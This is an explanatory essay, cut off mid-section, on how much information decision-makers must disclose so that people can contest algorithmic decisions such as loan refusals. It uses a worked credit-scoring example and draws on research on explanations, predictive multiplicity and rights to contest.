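# How much must be disclosed for outsiders to contest an AI decision

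## How a model's score becomes a decision about a person

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a statistical model to decide, or help decide, what happens to a person. Banks use such models to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to allot benefits. The organisation that decides is the decision-maker, and the person it decides about is the decision subject. A decision subject who thinks a refusal was wrong or unlawful may contest it, which means asking someone to review or revoke it. Contesting differs from seeking recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to do better next time. To contest a refusal, she needs some information about how the decision-maker reached it. So do the other outsiders who may look into it: representatives, auditors, journalists, regulators and courts. People disagree about how much information they should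 get, because others could use it to do harm.

### From data to a score

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. Nobody can observe that on the day of the application, so the lender infers it from things it can measure (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*). Each measured item, such as income or the number of missed payments, is called a feature. The applicant supplies some features, the lender takes others from its own databases, and it may gather more from public records and court judgments.

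A model is a fixed rule that turns features into an output, here a score. Take an imaginary lender with this rule:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debts + 4 × years at address − 15 × missed payments

Income and debts are in thousands of euros, and the lender accepts anyone who scores 50 or more. Ana applies for a loan. Her file shows an income of 30, debts of 6, three years at her address and one missed payment, so her score is 60 − 18 + 12 − 15 = 39, and the lender refuses her. But the missed payment is a recording error, and without it she would have scored 54 and got the loan.

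The weights in a rule like this usually come from training data on past borrowers and how their loans turned out. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, by Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven (2026), goes through the steps on a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Each record lists ten features and whether the borrower fell more than 90 days behind. They dropped age and number of dependents on ethical grounds and set aside 30% of the records for testing. Then they divided each remaining feature into ranges and measured how well each range separates good payers from defaulters. Monthly incomes up to 2,692, for example, account for 13.1% of the good payers in the training data and 17.6% of the defaulters. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these shares, ln(0.131/0.176) ≈ −0.30, is the range's "weight of evidence", and it is negative because a low income points towards default.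 Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then determines how much each feature should count alongside the others. Finally, the results are rescaled to whole points so that every 20 extra points double the estimated odds that the borrower will not default.

In the sample scorecard that opens the paper, an applicant with no payment 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, an applicant with one gets −13, and an applicant with two or more gets −29. The first late payment therefore lowers the score by 21 points, which cuts the estimated odds of repayment to a little under half of what they were. No applicant would guess from common sense that someone whose income is missing from the file gets 2 points, while someone who earns 6,000 a month gets none. The difference follows from the training data, where 5.5% of the borrowers with no income on file defaulted, against 6.4% of those who earned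 between 5,382 and 7,059.

### From a score to a decision

A score becomes a decision when the decision-maker compares it with a threshold. Ana's lender set its threshold at 50. If it had chosen 35, Ana would have got her loan even with the false entry in her file.

Data alone cannot determine where to set the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues treat it as an ethical choice, since it fixes how much risk of a wrong decision the lender will accept. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, use a measure that weighs defaulters caught against good payers refused. If a lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is *p* or more, catching one defaulter counts as a gain of 1 and refusing one good payer counts as a loss of *p*/(1 − *p*). At a threshold of 10%, the loss is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so the lender is acting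 as if it were worth refusing up to nine good customers to avoid one bad loan. An applicant might well want to dispute that ratio, but she would first have to learn the threshold and the risk of default it corresponds to.

The threshold also divides all possible applicants into two groups, separated by the decision boundary. For Ana's lender, the boundary consists of every combination of features that scores exactly 50. A person with Ana's debts, three years at one address and one missed payment needs an income of 35,500 euros to reach it. Without the missed payment, the same person needs 28,000. Ana earns 30,000, so the lender would have approved her if her file had not falsely listed a missed payment.

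A lender decides using recorded data and an estimated probability of repayment, and either can be wrong. In the notation of Freiesleben and colleagues, *x* stands for a person's true features, *p*(*x*) for the true probability that someone with those features repays, and *τ* for the threshold. The lender means to accept when *p*(*x*) > *τ*, but it has only the recorded features *x̃* and a model's estimate *p̂*, so it accepts when *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*. Ana's problem is entirely in *x̃*, and her lender's formula and arithmetic may be faultless. Such errors are hard for an applicant to notice because she typically knows only the data she entered herself. She may not know that her file contains a duplicate entry in her credit history or a court judgment against someone with the same name. Even a lender with perfect data and a perfect model would refuse some people who would have repaid, since *p*(*x*)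 is only a probability.

Real scores can be nearly as simple as Ana's. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, adds up points for twelve criteria to reach a score between 100 and 999. One is how long a person has had their current address, which earns nothing in the first months and 94 points after twenty years. Payment history counts for more. According to SCHUFA, a person with a clean record gets 264 points, and one who has just settled an unpaid claim gets 100. While a claim remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and reports the claim to companies that ask. The bank, rather than SCHUFA, decides whether to lend, and it combines the score with other data. A refused applicant may therefore have two organisations to question, each of which can explain only part of the decision.

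### What the lender could disclose

Outsiders who test models distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, they can only put data into the model and read the result. With white-box access, they can also inspect the intermediate steps of the calculation and the parameters, which are the numbers set during training (2, −3, 4 and −15 in Ana's case). *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results.

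Ana has less than black-box access. She has one answer, to one set of inputs, and nobody has shown her the inputs. Her lender could tell her a good deal more without opening everything. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, object to the habit of treating an algorithm as either disclosed or secret, because a decision-maker can release many separate things, at different times and to different people. From least to most, Ana's lender could disclose:

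1. The fact that it used a model.
2. Her own data: income 30, debts 6, three years at the address, one missed payment.
3. The main reasons for the refusal. The largest deduction in Ana's score is the 18 points for her debts, so a letter that named only the top reason would be accurate and would leave the error hidden.
4. Her score, 39, preferably with the threshold beside it.
5. A counterfactual explanation, which is a statement of what would have had to be different in the data for the decision to change. "With an income of 35,500 euros we would have accepted you" is one. "With no missed payment we would have accepted you" is another, and the lender chooses which to send.
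6. Answers to what-if queries. Here Ana chooses the altered data and the lender returns the model's result. She could ask for her score with no missed payments and get 54. The lender might set a query budget, a limit on how many such questions one person may put.
7. The formula, with its weights and threshold.
8. The source code or the full set of parameters. Ana's lender has only four weights, and the formula already contains them, but the code would also show how the lender prepares its data: what counts as a missed payment, say, or what happens when an income is missing. A large neural network has no short formula, and its parameters may number in the billions.
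9. The training data, which is to say other people's records.

The order roughly follows how much each item reveals about the model and other people, which is a poor guide to how much it helps Ana. The second item is enough for her to find the error, the sixth would let her show that the error changed the result, and the ninth would hardly help her at all. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes an applicant in a similar position, whose lender cites a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. She understands the refusal but still cannot check the data behind it, try out changes or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

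A public formula doesn't make up for a wrong file either. SCHUFA lets people work out their new score from their own data, which puts it at the seventh step. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, draws on complaints that reached consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Several people could not tell why their score had dropped. One man disputed the recorded age of his address. He said SCHUFA did not tell him where the entry had come from and would correct it only if he produced a registration certificate, which he would have to pay for. The advice centres pass on especially striking cases, so the complaints don't show how common such problems are. They do suggest that a person can have the whole formula and still be stuck at the second item on the list.

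### Who is asking

A lawyer, union or consumer adviser who acts for Ana needs the same information she does, and often more of the background. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders who face AI evidence in court, describes the confidence level of a model's output as useful to both decision subjects and their representatives. It also mentions accounts of how the organisation reached its decision, including the part people played.

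An auditor needs results for many people, because Ana's file alone can't show whether the model errs too often, or more often for one group than for another. Journalists may investigate the same question. ProPublica, an American news organisation, investigated COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that ProPublica's case rested on false positive rates: among people who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often. The developer answered with a different measure of fairness, on which the tool did well. Both arguments were about groups, so neither needed a particular defendant's record.

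Such figures do not belong on Ana's list because they describe how the model performs across a population. Cofone and Strandburg would require decision-makers to publish error rates and the distribution of outcomes across groups, arguing that neither would help a competitor or a cheat. Regulators may want the same figures for a whole market. A court deciding Ana's case may want her file as well as the wider figures to judge it against.

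In practice, access depends heavily on who is asking. Vadlamani and colleagues list the usual arrangements. A company's own staff have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have an intermediate level called grey-box access, and regulators have either grey-box or full white-box access. Researchers, campaign groups and users have only black-box access. Outside evaluators with a formal role in assessing the most advanced AI models also typically have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

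A lender cannot always keep these audiences apart. Cofone and Strandburg point out that decision subjects and competitors are also members of the public, and whatever Ana's lender tells every refused applicant will also reach a rival firm's employee who applies for a loan and is refused. Each step down the list may help Ana or an auditor show that a refusal was wrong, but it may also help a competitor copy the model (model extraction), an intruder infer private facts about the people in the training data (model inversion, among other methods), or an applicant raise her score without becoming any more likely to repay.

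## What contesting a decision means

If Ana writes to the lender to say that she never missed a payment, she is contesting the refusal. If she pays off some of her debts and applies again next year, she is seeking recourse. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate the two by whether a person wants to change a past decision or a future one. They call a decision contestable when the person it concerns gets information that supports a demand to have it revoked. "Revoked" here also covers review, correction and running the application again.

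### Recourse, justification and explanation

Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct. On her current file, Ana is 11 points short, and she could make them up by paying off about 3,700 euros of debt. Paying it off would be sound advice for someone who had missed a payment, but Ana had not, so she would be spending the money to make up for an error in her file.

The lender also has less reason to help her contest a decision. It may gain a customer by telling her how to qualify next time, but helping her find its mistake risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Huang and Grote therefore call contesting adversarial, and they warn that some decision-makers have an incentive to hide errors.

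Justification, in their terms, is about whether the lender should use the model at all. The evidence for it is the model's overall record: how often it errs, whether it does worse for some groups, and whether it measures the right thing. (Some hospital models, for example, predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the care they needed.) Experts gather this evidence, and the people who build and use the model bear the burden of proof, whereas Ana bears it when she contests her refusal. A lender may have good grounds for using a model that is right about 95% of applicants, but those grounds don't help someone in the other 5%.

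An explanation is one of several means of contesting a decision. Huang and Grote use the word "information" rather than "explanation" in their definition because some useful facts explain nothing. If the model's prediction about Ana was very uncertain, knowing that would help her argue for a second look, though it wouldn't tell her why she was refused. The record of a missed payment in her file isn't an explanation either, but it is the most useful thing the lender could show her. Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that the model decides alone. If a loan officer had the last word, Ana would also need to know how the officer interpreted the score.

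### Enough to start a review, enough to overturn a decision

How much information Ana needs depends on whether she needs to get the decision reviewed or reversed. Huang and Grote say information meets the "trigger standard" if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that someone ought to review the decision, and the "overturn standard" if it is enough to reverse the decision. They use the trigger standard in their definition, and add that what counts as compelling evidence varies with the law or practice in question.

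To meet the trigger standard, Ana only needs the lender to show her the entry for the missed payment, because she already has a bank statement showing that she paid on time. She doesn't need to know her score, the weights or the threshold.

To meet the overturn standard, Ana must also show that the error changed the result, and not every error does. Suppose the missed payment had been real and the lender's only error had been to record three years at her address instead of four. Correcting it would add 4 points and raise her score to 43, which would still be refused. Ana can't tell from the file alone whether her actual error changed the result. She also needs the formula and threshold, or a what-if query that returns her corrected score of 54 and the passing score of 50.

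Ana could also leave this step to the lender. If the lender corrects the file, reruns the model and reports the result honestly, she needs to know only enough to start the review. If she has to prove her case to a court, or doesn't trust the lender to rerun the model, she needs the rest of the information herself. So a good review procedure can replace a good deal of disclosure.

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) proposes Australian administrative law as a guide for algorithmic decisions. That law has procedures of both kinds. A merits review examines the facts, law and policy to determine whether the decision was right, and can replace it. Judicial review covers only whether the process was lawful, and a court that finds it unlawful can order the original decision-maker to decide again. Someone entitled to appeal can first request a statement of reasons, which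 should set out the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision. If Ana's lender were a government agency, the missed payment ought to appear among the findings of fact, and that would be enough for her to ask for a merits review.

### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

So far "error" has meant a false entry in a file. Freiesleben and colleagues give a more general definition. To the notation introduced earlier, in which *τ* is the threshold, they add *y*, which is 1 if the person would in fact repay and 0 if not. This gives three decisions to compare:

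- The actual decision, which rests on the model's estimate from the recorded features, accepts the applicant if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*.
- The epistemically correct decision, which rests on the true probability given the true features, accepts the applicant if *p*(*x*) > *τ*.
- The normatively correct decision accepts the applicant if *y* = 1.

A decision is epistemically wrong if it differs from the second of these, meaning it isn't what the person's true features warrant at the chosen threshold. It is normatively wrong if it differs from the third, meaning it is wrong about the outcome itself. The norm here is the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay, not a moral standard.

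Suppose the lender's formula measures risk correctly, so that a score of 50 marks the most risk it will accept. Ana's true score is 54 and the lender refused her, so the refusal was epistemically wrong. Whether it was also normatively wrong depends on whether she would have repaid, which nobody can find out because she never got the loan. A second applicant, Ben, has a file identical to Ana's, but he really did miss a payment.

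| Refused applicant | Would have repaid | Would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (true score 54) | Wrong in both senses | Epistemically wrong only |
| Ben (true score 39) | Normatively wrong only | Right in both senses |

Ana has a case whether or not she would have repaid, because the lender did not apply its own standard to her true circumstances. Ben has a case only if he would have repaid, and his four features cannot show that. He would need evidence the formula does not use, such as a new permanent job.

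Freiesleben and colleagues treat a normative error as the stronger ground for reversal, but in lending it is harder to prove because the outcome lies in the future. A student whom a school's software flags for cheating can prove an error more easily, because the event in question is in the past and her drafts may show whether she cheated.

A much weaker finding is that the model misjudges some hypothetical applicant similar to the real one. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so this finding can't overturn a decision, but it may give a person a reason to start asking questions.

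Under these definitions, a person contesting a decision holds the decision-maker to standards it has already accepted. This is useful in practice because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and it is awkward for a lender to disown its own threshold in a negotiation. But Ana can't use these definitions to argue that the threshold is too strict. The definitions also miss some unlawful decisions. If a protected characteristic such as ethnicity predicted default, a model that used it could be epistemically correct and still discriminate. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge such ethical grounds but leave them to the literature on fairness. Huang and Grote's definition is narrow but covers more, because it includes discrimination among the grounds for contesting a decision.

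### Wider definitions

Neither definition covers an objection to the rule itself. Ana's lender awards 4 points for each year at the same address, so a tenant who has to move every two years never gets more than 8 points for this, however reliably she pays. Ana may think the lender shouldn't score time at an address at all, and several writers would count that objection as contesting the decision too.

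*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) describes a contestable system as one that people can intervene in throughout its life, and that both decision subjects and third parties can challenge. The legal scholar Almada wants the process to start earlier, by having a representative sample of the people affected help design the system, so that fewer of them have anything to contest later.

In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) found similar demands outside academia when they analysed 65 submissions on an AI ethics framework that the Australian government proposed in 2019. The draft would have let people challenge "the use or output of the algorithm", and "use" already covers objections to automation itself. One respondent claimed that everyone has a right to have a person make the final decision. Others wanted the draft to also cover the algorithm's design,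 its training data and decision rules, any human decision-maker's role, and effects on whole groups. Victoria's information commissioner suggested that people whom an algorithm might affect in future should also be able to contest it. The respondents were mostly companies and academics, so the study is limited evidence of what the wider public would want.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They want this right to supplement rules that govern whole systems in advance. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further and calls for group rights to contest AI systems.

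The choice of definition changes what the lender has to disclose. Ana can challenge the false entry once she has seen her file. The tenant needs to know why the lender counts years at an address, how well they predict repayment and which groups this disadvantages, and none of that is in anyone's file. Huang and Grote keep the definition narrow because the information that would justify using a model on a whole population may be quite different from the information one person needs about one decision. Several of the Australian respondents similarly doubted that individuals could detect biased training data or discrimination by themselves, and recommended audits and independent oversight to find them.

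This is a good reason to ask separately what each kind of challenge requires. The wider complaints may be just as serious, and the two kinds can overlap. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* (2024) points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error. Ana's missed payment, for example, might come from a faulty data feed that has produced the same error for thousands of other people.

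### Does a right to contest require a right to information?

Many lawyers and philosophers think so. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to understand and respond to decisions that shape her life. Contesting them is a central part of that. Applied to someone like Ana, the argument has five premises:

1. People have a right to contest decisions that seriously affect them.
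2. A right to contest is worthless to a person who has no means of using it.
3. To use it, she must be able to point to something that suggests an error.
4. Often only the decision-maker has the information that would let her do this.
5. The decision-maker can disclose that information at a cost that doesn't outweigh her interest in having it.

Therefore the decision-maker owes her the information.

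The first premise has support in law, including Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and Freiesleben and colleagues defend the second. The fourth was at issue in a 2017 case in Houston, where the school district used a statistical model to rate teachers and ended some of their contracts based on the ratings. According to Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), twelve teachers and their union successfully argued that they could not meaningfully challenge the dismissals because the company behind the model treated its source code and methods as trade secrets.

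The third premise is open to doubt, because a lender could review every refusal on request without requiring grounds, and then nobody would need information to start a review. This would be expensive, and Adobe told the Australian government that even ordinary internal reviews could burden small businesses. It also wouldn't help Ana, because a reviewer who ran the same file through the same formula would get 39 again. Somebody has to tell the reviewer that the entry is false, and Ana can't do that until she knows it exists.

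Most of the opposition concerns cost and feasibility, and its target is usually a right to explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises three problems:

- To explain a decision is, at least in part, to identify what made a difference to it, and for complex models it isn't clear that anyone can reliably do so.
- People often want a reason as well. An applicant who learns that her short loan history counted against her may ask why it matters. It could be a sign of how responsibly she uses credit, or it could merely go along with being rich. Taylor thinks it is a mistake to ask a machine for its reasons, much as it would be to ask a cloud why it rained.
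- Taking the demand seriously would mean scrutinising banks and public agencies far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised bank managers.

One recommendation is to judge automated decisions by their outcomes. On this view, if a lender's model consistently favours the rich, that is sufficient grounds to object, regardless of how the model works.

None of this is a strong reason against showing Ana her file. Her lender can read her four features off a screen, and she doesn't need the model's reasons to see that one of them is false. The objection about reasons is weaker even for the rest of the formula, since people at the lender chose the threshold and decided to use the model. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect the reasons of the company using it, and that if a secretive company opened up, one could reasonably ask for them. So where the opacity is company policy, her argument helps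 outsiders cope with the secrecy but doesn't excuse it. Her argument has more force against a large neural network that its own developers can't explain. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) answers that case by restricting the role of AI, on the grounds that people who make the decision themselves, and do more than check a model's output, can explain it even when the system that helped them is opaque.

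Grote and Paulo, in *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025), doubt that explanations would help even if decision-makers could give them, because interpreting one correctly takes statistical training and knowledge of the field, which most people lack. They would rather have independent institutions establish that models are safe, as happens with medicines. Their worry is serious when the explanation is a table of feature weights, but much less so when it identifies a false entry in a payment record.

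In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a right to explanation would usually be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way of getting what people want from it. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Rarity alone, however, doesn't rule out a right. Few defendants are innocent people whom only a right of appeal would save, and that is no argument against appeals. The rarity of the cases has to be weighed against the effort of catching them. Sending Ana her own data takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even if few files contain errors, but explaining a complex model to every refused applicant might take too much.

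Huang and Grote reply that all these alternatives leave out the individual's agency. Outcome audits and expert certification may improve decisions on average, but under them Ana can do nothing about her own refusal except wait for someone else to take an interest. Taylor herself says it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy. Huang and Grote propose help for decision subjects, including trained case workers, but leave open how much cost is tolerable.

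Ana's case also supports their conclusion on practical grounds, for readers who don't value agency for its own sake. A false record of a missed payment looks exactly like a true one, so an inspector could check the arithmetic in her file, find it correct and miss the error. Ana is the person most likely to spot it, because she made the payment.

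## What a person must know for each ground of challenge

Ana needs only her own record to start a challenge. Applicants with other complaints need facts they can't find out on their own, such as which features the lender uses, what an equally good model would have decided, or how the lender treats thousands of other people.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision by the decision-maker's own standards: false entries in a person's data, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts the model ignored. Discrimination adds two more grounds. The lender may have used a factor it should not have, or its model may treat one group worse than another. The table shows the minimum a person must know for each ground.

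| Ground | Enough to ask for a review | Enough to argue for a different decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The person's own record, as the model used it | The result on the corrected record |
| Inadmissible factor | The list of features | The result without that factor |
| Unreliable prediction | How many equally good models disagree about the person | A reason to believe the models that would accept her |
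| Ignored evidence | The list of features, and somewhere to send more evidence | An estimate of how far the new evidence changes the probability of repayment |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Results for each group | Those results, and a link between the disparity and the person's own refusal |

### Wrong data

Ana's record is almost the only thing the lender could disclose that would expose the false entry. Statistics on how often the model errs would contain nothing specific to her. If the lender told her that a hundred other models had also rejected her application, her case would look weaker than it is, because all of them would have used the same false entry.

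She could also find the error by arithmetic if the lender gave her its formula and her score but not her record. She would calculate 54 from what she knows about herself, and the lender's figure is 39. The difference of 15 equals the deduction for one missed payment. But this works only because the formula is short and the record contains a single error. With fifty features or two errors, many mistakes could produce the same difference, and she would need the record to tell which the lender had made.

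To challenge a decision on the ground that the data were wrong, a person needs to see the record as the model used it. If a credit bureau corrects an entry the week after a refusal, an applicant who then asks for her file will receive the corrected one and conclude that the data were fine.

Freiesleben and colleagues set three conditions for a reversal: the model decides correctly when it has the right data, the person can prove what the right data are, and the corrected data change the result. If all three hold, the original decision was epistemically wrong. No real model fully meets the first condition, but a lender would find it hard to say so because it would be casting doubt on the model it uses for everyone else.

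Some entries depend on a choice by the lender and are not simply true or false. A self-employed applicant may earn 24,000 euros one year and 34,000 the next. If her debts and years at her address match Ana's and she has never missed a payment, her score is 42 on the lower income and 62 on the higher one. The lender has to enter a single income figure, and its choice of year determines whether she gets the loan. To dispute that choice, she needs to know both the figure and how the lender arrived at it.

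### An inadmissible factor

Suppose the lender also takes 10 points from anyone who lives in a district where many borrowers have defaulted. Two residents score 43 and 30, so the lender refuses both. Without the deduction, they would have scored 53 and 40. Both can object to the rule, but only the one who scored 43 would have been approved without it.

A person needs only the list of features to raise the objection. Amsterdam, for instance, planned to use a model to prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals, and described it in a public register of the city's algorithms. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) summarises the entry, which lists name, date of birth and gender among the data. A homeowner who read it could reasonably ask why the city needed her gender to decide whom to investigate. She could not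 learn from the register whether her gender had affected her own score.

To find that out, she would need the result without the factor, and there are two ways to calculate it. The lender in the example could delete the 10-point deduction and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. Or it could train a new model on data without the district, but that model might give more weight to something that varies with the district, such as years at the same address. The applicant who scored 43 would pass under the first method and might fail under the second. So a lender that reports "the district made no difference" should also report which method it used.

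The same problem limits what anyone can conclude from a list that contains no protected attributes. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that leaving out a protected attribute often fails to prevent discrimination, because other features can stand in for it. An applicant may suspect from the list that years at an address stands in for ethnicity, but to confirm it she needs data on many people, not just her own file.

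### An unreliable prediction

Training a model involves choices that the data don't determine. Some are deliberate, such as the type of model, and others follow convention. A few are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the computer's random draws. Models trained with different choices may predict equally well overall and still disagree about particular people. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity, and they call a group of equally good models a Rashomon set.

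Take a new applicant, Carla, whose file is accurate. Her lender trains 100 equally good models, of which 70 refuse her and 30 accept her. At the lender's threshold, either acceptance or refusal is the epistemically correct decision about Carla, and it stays the same whichever model the lender uses. If acceptance is correct, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. At least 30 are therefore wrong in either case. Freiesleben and colleagues state this as a lower bound:

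probability that a randomly drawn model is wrong about Carla ≥ min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30

The 30% lower bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone has seen what it decides. It doesn't mean that Carla's refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because she already knows that her lender's model refused her. Her refusal is wrong only if acceptance was correct, and the split among the models doesn't settle how likely that is. Suppose acceptance is correct for 10 in every 100 applicants with a 70–30 split. A refusal like Carla's then has a 10% chance of being wrong, even though a randomly drawn model would be wrong about such applicants 34% of the time (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30). If acceptance were correct for 60 in every 100 applicants with the same split, her refusal would have a 60% chance of being wrong.

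Even if all 100 models agree and the bound is zero, the refusal may be wrong, because the models learned from the same data and may share its faults. The bound also assumes that the person's features are accurate, so it doesn't apply to Ana's case.

Carla would need to know how many models the lender compared, because small sets tend to understate disagreement. If 70% of all equally good models would refuse her and the lender trains only two, those two will agree 58% of the time, and the estimated bound will be zero. Otherwise it will be 0.5, so the average estimate is 0.21 instead of 0.30. She would also need to know how the lender chose the models, because a lender that wanted to look certain could pick near-copies of the model it already uses. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing them at random from the plausible, high-performing models, without regard to the features of the person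 asking. They admit this would burden the lender, which would have to train many models and hold each to the same standards of fairness.

The range of the estimates would help her too. Say the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. If all 100 estimates for Carla lie between 78% and 82%, she is a borderline applicant under every model. If they run from 50% to 95%, the lender doesn't know much about people like her, and she has a much better argument for asking it to find out more.

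Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can be sufficient for reversal. A 70–30 split seems too weak for that. If 30 accepting models were enough to overturn a refusal, 30 refusing models should be enough to overturn an acceptance, and the lender could defend neither decision. The split is a better reason to have a person review the decision.

When people make the final decision, disagreement among models may not affect the outcome much. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions that tested whether decisions depended on which of two equally defensible scores the reviewers saw. The experiment found little evidence that they did, possibly because reviewers gave the score little weight compared with essays, recommendation letters and the applicant's background. An applicant to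 such a college would gain little from learning that another model would have scored her higher. But if a lender lets the model decide, an applicant whom two models place on opposite sides of the threshold would get the loan under one model and be refused under the other.

### Ignored evidence

Ben did miss a payment, but he has just started a permanent job, which the lender's formula doesn't include. He could learn this from the list of features the formula uses. He would then need an address to send his employment contract to, and someone at the lender with the authority to act on it.

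Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact like this "overruling evidence" if considering it would move the probability of repayment across the threshold. The burden of explanation falls on the applicant. Ben has to argue that his contract makes enough of a difference, because the lender has no weight for permanent jobs and probably no model that includes them. The researchers expect such cases to end in negotiation, and think lenders should be most willing to listen when the model performs poorly or is very uncertain about the person. So Ben would also benefit from knowing how accurate the model is and how far equally good models disagree about him. Some people will have no evidence to send, such as an applicant who will repay because she is going to win the lottery.

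This ground is based on Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a theorem: if the probabilities are correct, using additional features never increases the expected number of normative errors, which here means mistakes about who would repay. The theorem is stated for any threshold, but its proof assumes that accepting everyone above the threshold produces the fewest mistakes. In general, that is true only for a threshold of one half, because a lender makes the fewest mistakes by accepting everyone who is more likely than not to repay.

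With a threshold of 0.8, more evidence can lead to more errors. If 200 applicants look identical to the lender, each with a repayment probability of 0.895, it accepts all of them and 21 default. Suppose the lender then learns one more fact, which divides them into 100 who are certain to repay and 100 whose probability is 0.79, so the average is still 0.895. It accepts the first hundred, who all repay, and refuses the second hundred, of whom 79 would have repaid. Mistakes rise from 21 to 79.

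A different version of the theorem, which weights mistakes by how bad they are for the lender, does hold. By setting its threshold at 0.8, the lender treats accepting one defaulter as being as bad as refusing four good payers. The original 21 mistakes then count as 21 units and the later 79 count as 79/4, or 19.75. So the extra fact leaves the lender slightly better off by its own weighting, while 79 people who would have repaid lose their loans.

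This weakens the general claim that decisions based on more evidence are fairer to applicants, but it barely weakens Ben's case, because he is offering one fact about himself and would offer it only if it helped him. The lender does have to allow for the fact that applicants tend to volunteer only what helps them. For example, an applicant who is about to lose her job is unlikely to say so.

### Unequal treatment of groups

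Suppose the lender refuses 40% of tenants and 20% of homeowners. A refused tenant could not discover this from her own record, her score and the formula. She would need the lender's results for each group, or enough other people's files to calculate the rates herself.

Refusal rates alone would give her reason to ask questions, but tenants might in fact default more often than homeowners. Comparing errors would be more informative, but this is hard in lending because nobody learns whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. The lender can at least report how many of the tenants and how many of the homeowners it accepted later defaulted. A later section covers what auditors can prove from such figures.

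Proof of discrimination wouldn't settle the tenant's case. If a fair model would have refused 20 of every 100 tenants instead of 40, at least half of the refusals were unfair, but the totals don't show whether hers was one of them. To find out, someone would have to run her file through the fair model. On this ground, aggregate results may therefore be enough to have the model changed without getting her a loan.

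### What people ask for

Yurrita and colleagues tested what people want to know by using the Amsterdam system, which the city had not deployed by January 2024, as a scenario. In the summer of 2023 they interviewed 21 people in Europe and North America who had rented out their homes for short stays, with equal numbers having low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Each received a fictional letter in which their own city accused them of renting illegally, mentioned a possible penalty of up to 21,750 euros and gave them six weeks to object. They then saw an information sheet about the system, which listed the features that had raised their score, such as "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter +2.5".

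All 21 participants first asked why the system had flagged them, and the list of features did not answer that question. One participant wanted to know what they had done wrong and said, "Don't give me these numbers." This reaction is sensible, because a homeowner can't rebut a street code. If the city had dates on which guests supposedly stayed, she could show that she had a licence or was living there herself at the time.

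Participants became interested in the system itself mainly when they imagined that they had not rented out their home at all, because that is hard to prove. What they asked for then depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with little knowledge mostly didn't want to know how the system worked, since they couldn't see how to use the information. Those with medium knowledge asked about the data, with privacy and bias in mind. Only participants with experience of fairness in AI thought they could use details about the model and its development.

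So nearly everyone in the study could use the grounds that depend on a person's own facts, and a few could use the more technical ones. Many participants wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. Some thought that challenging the system would be more feasible if people who had received the letter joined together, since they could look for patterns in their cases. Those patterns would give them some of the group evidence that no individual has. Participants also agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their job, and one suggested that the city talk to people before sending any warning.

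The sample was small, at 21 people, and the accusation was fictional. The participants were also well educated, including nine computer scientists and engineers and four lawyers, so the wider public may find technical information even less useful.

### What people do

People who have actually lost something may behave differently. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), by Naveena Karusala and colleagues, examined denials of housing and land in two places where officials made the decisions without algorithms. Around Boston, the researchers held 15 interviews with applicants for housing assistance, case managers, lawyers and housing authority staff. Near Chennai in India, they spoke to officials, workers at a non-governmental organisation and 20 applicants for land deeds from Irula communities, a historically marginalised group.

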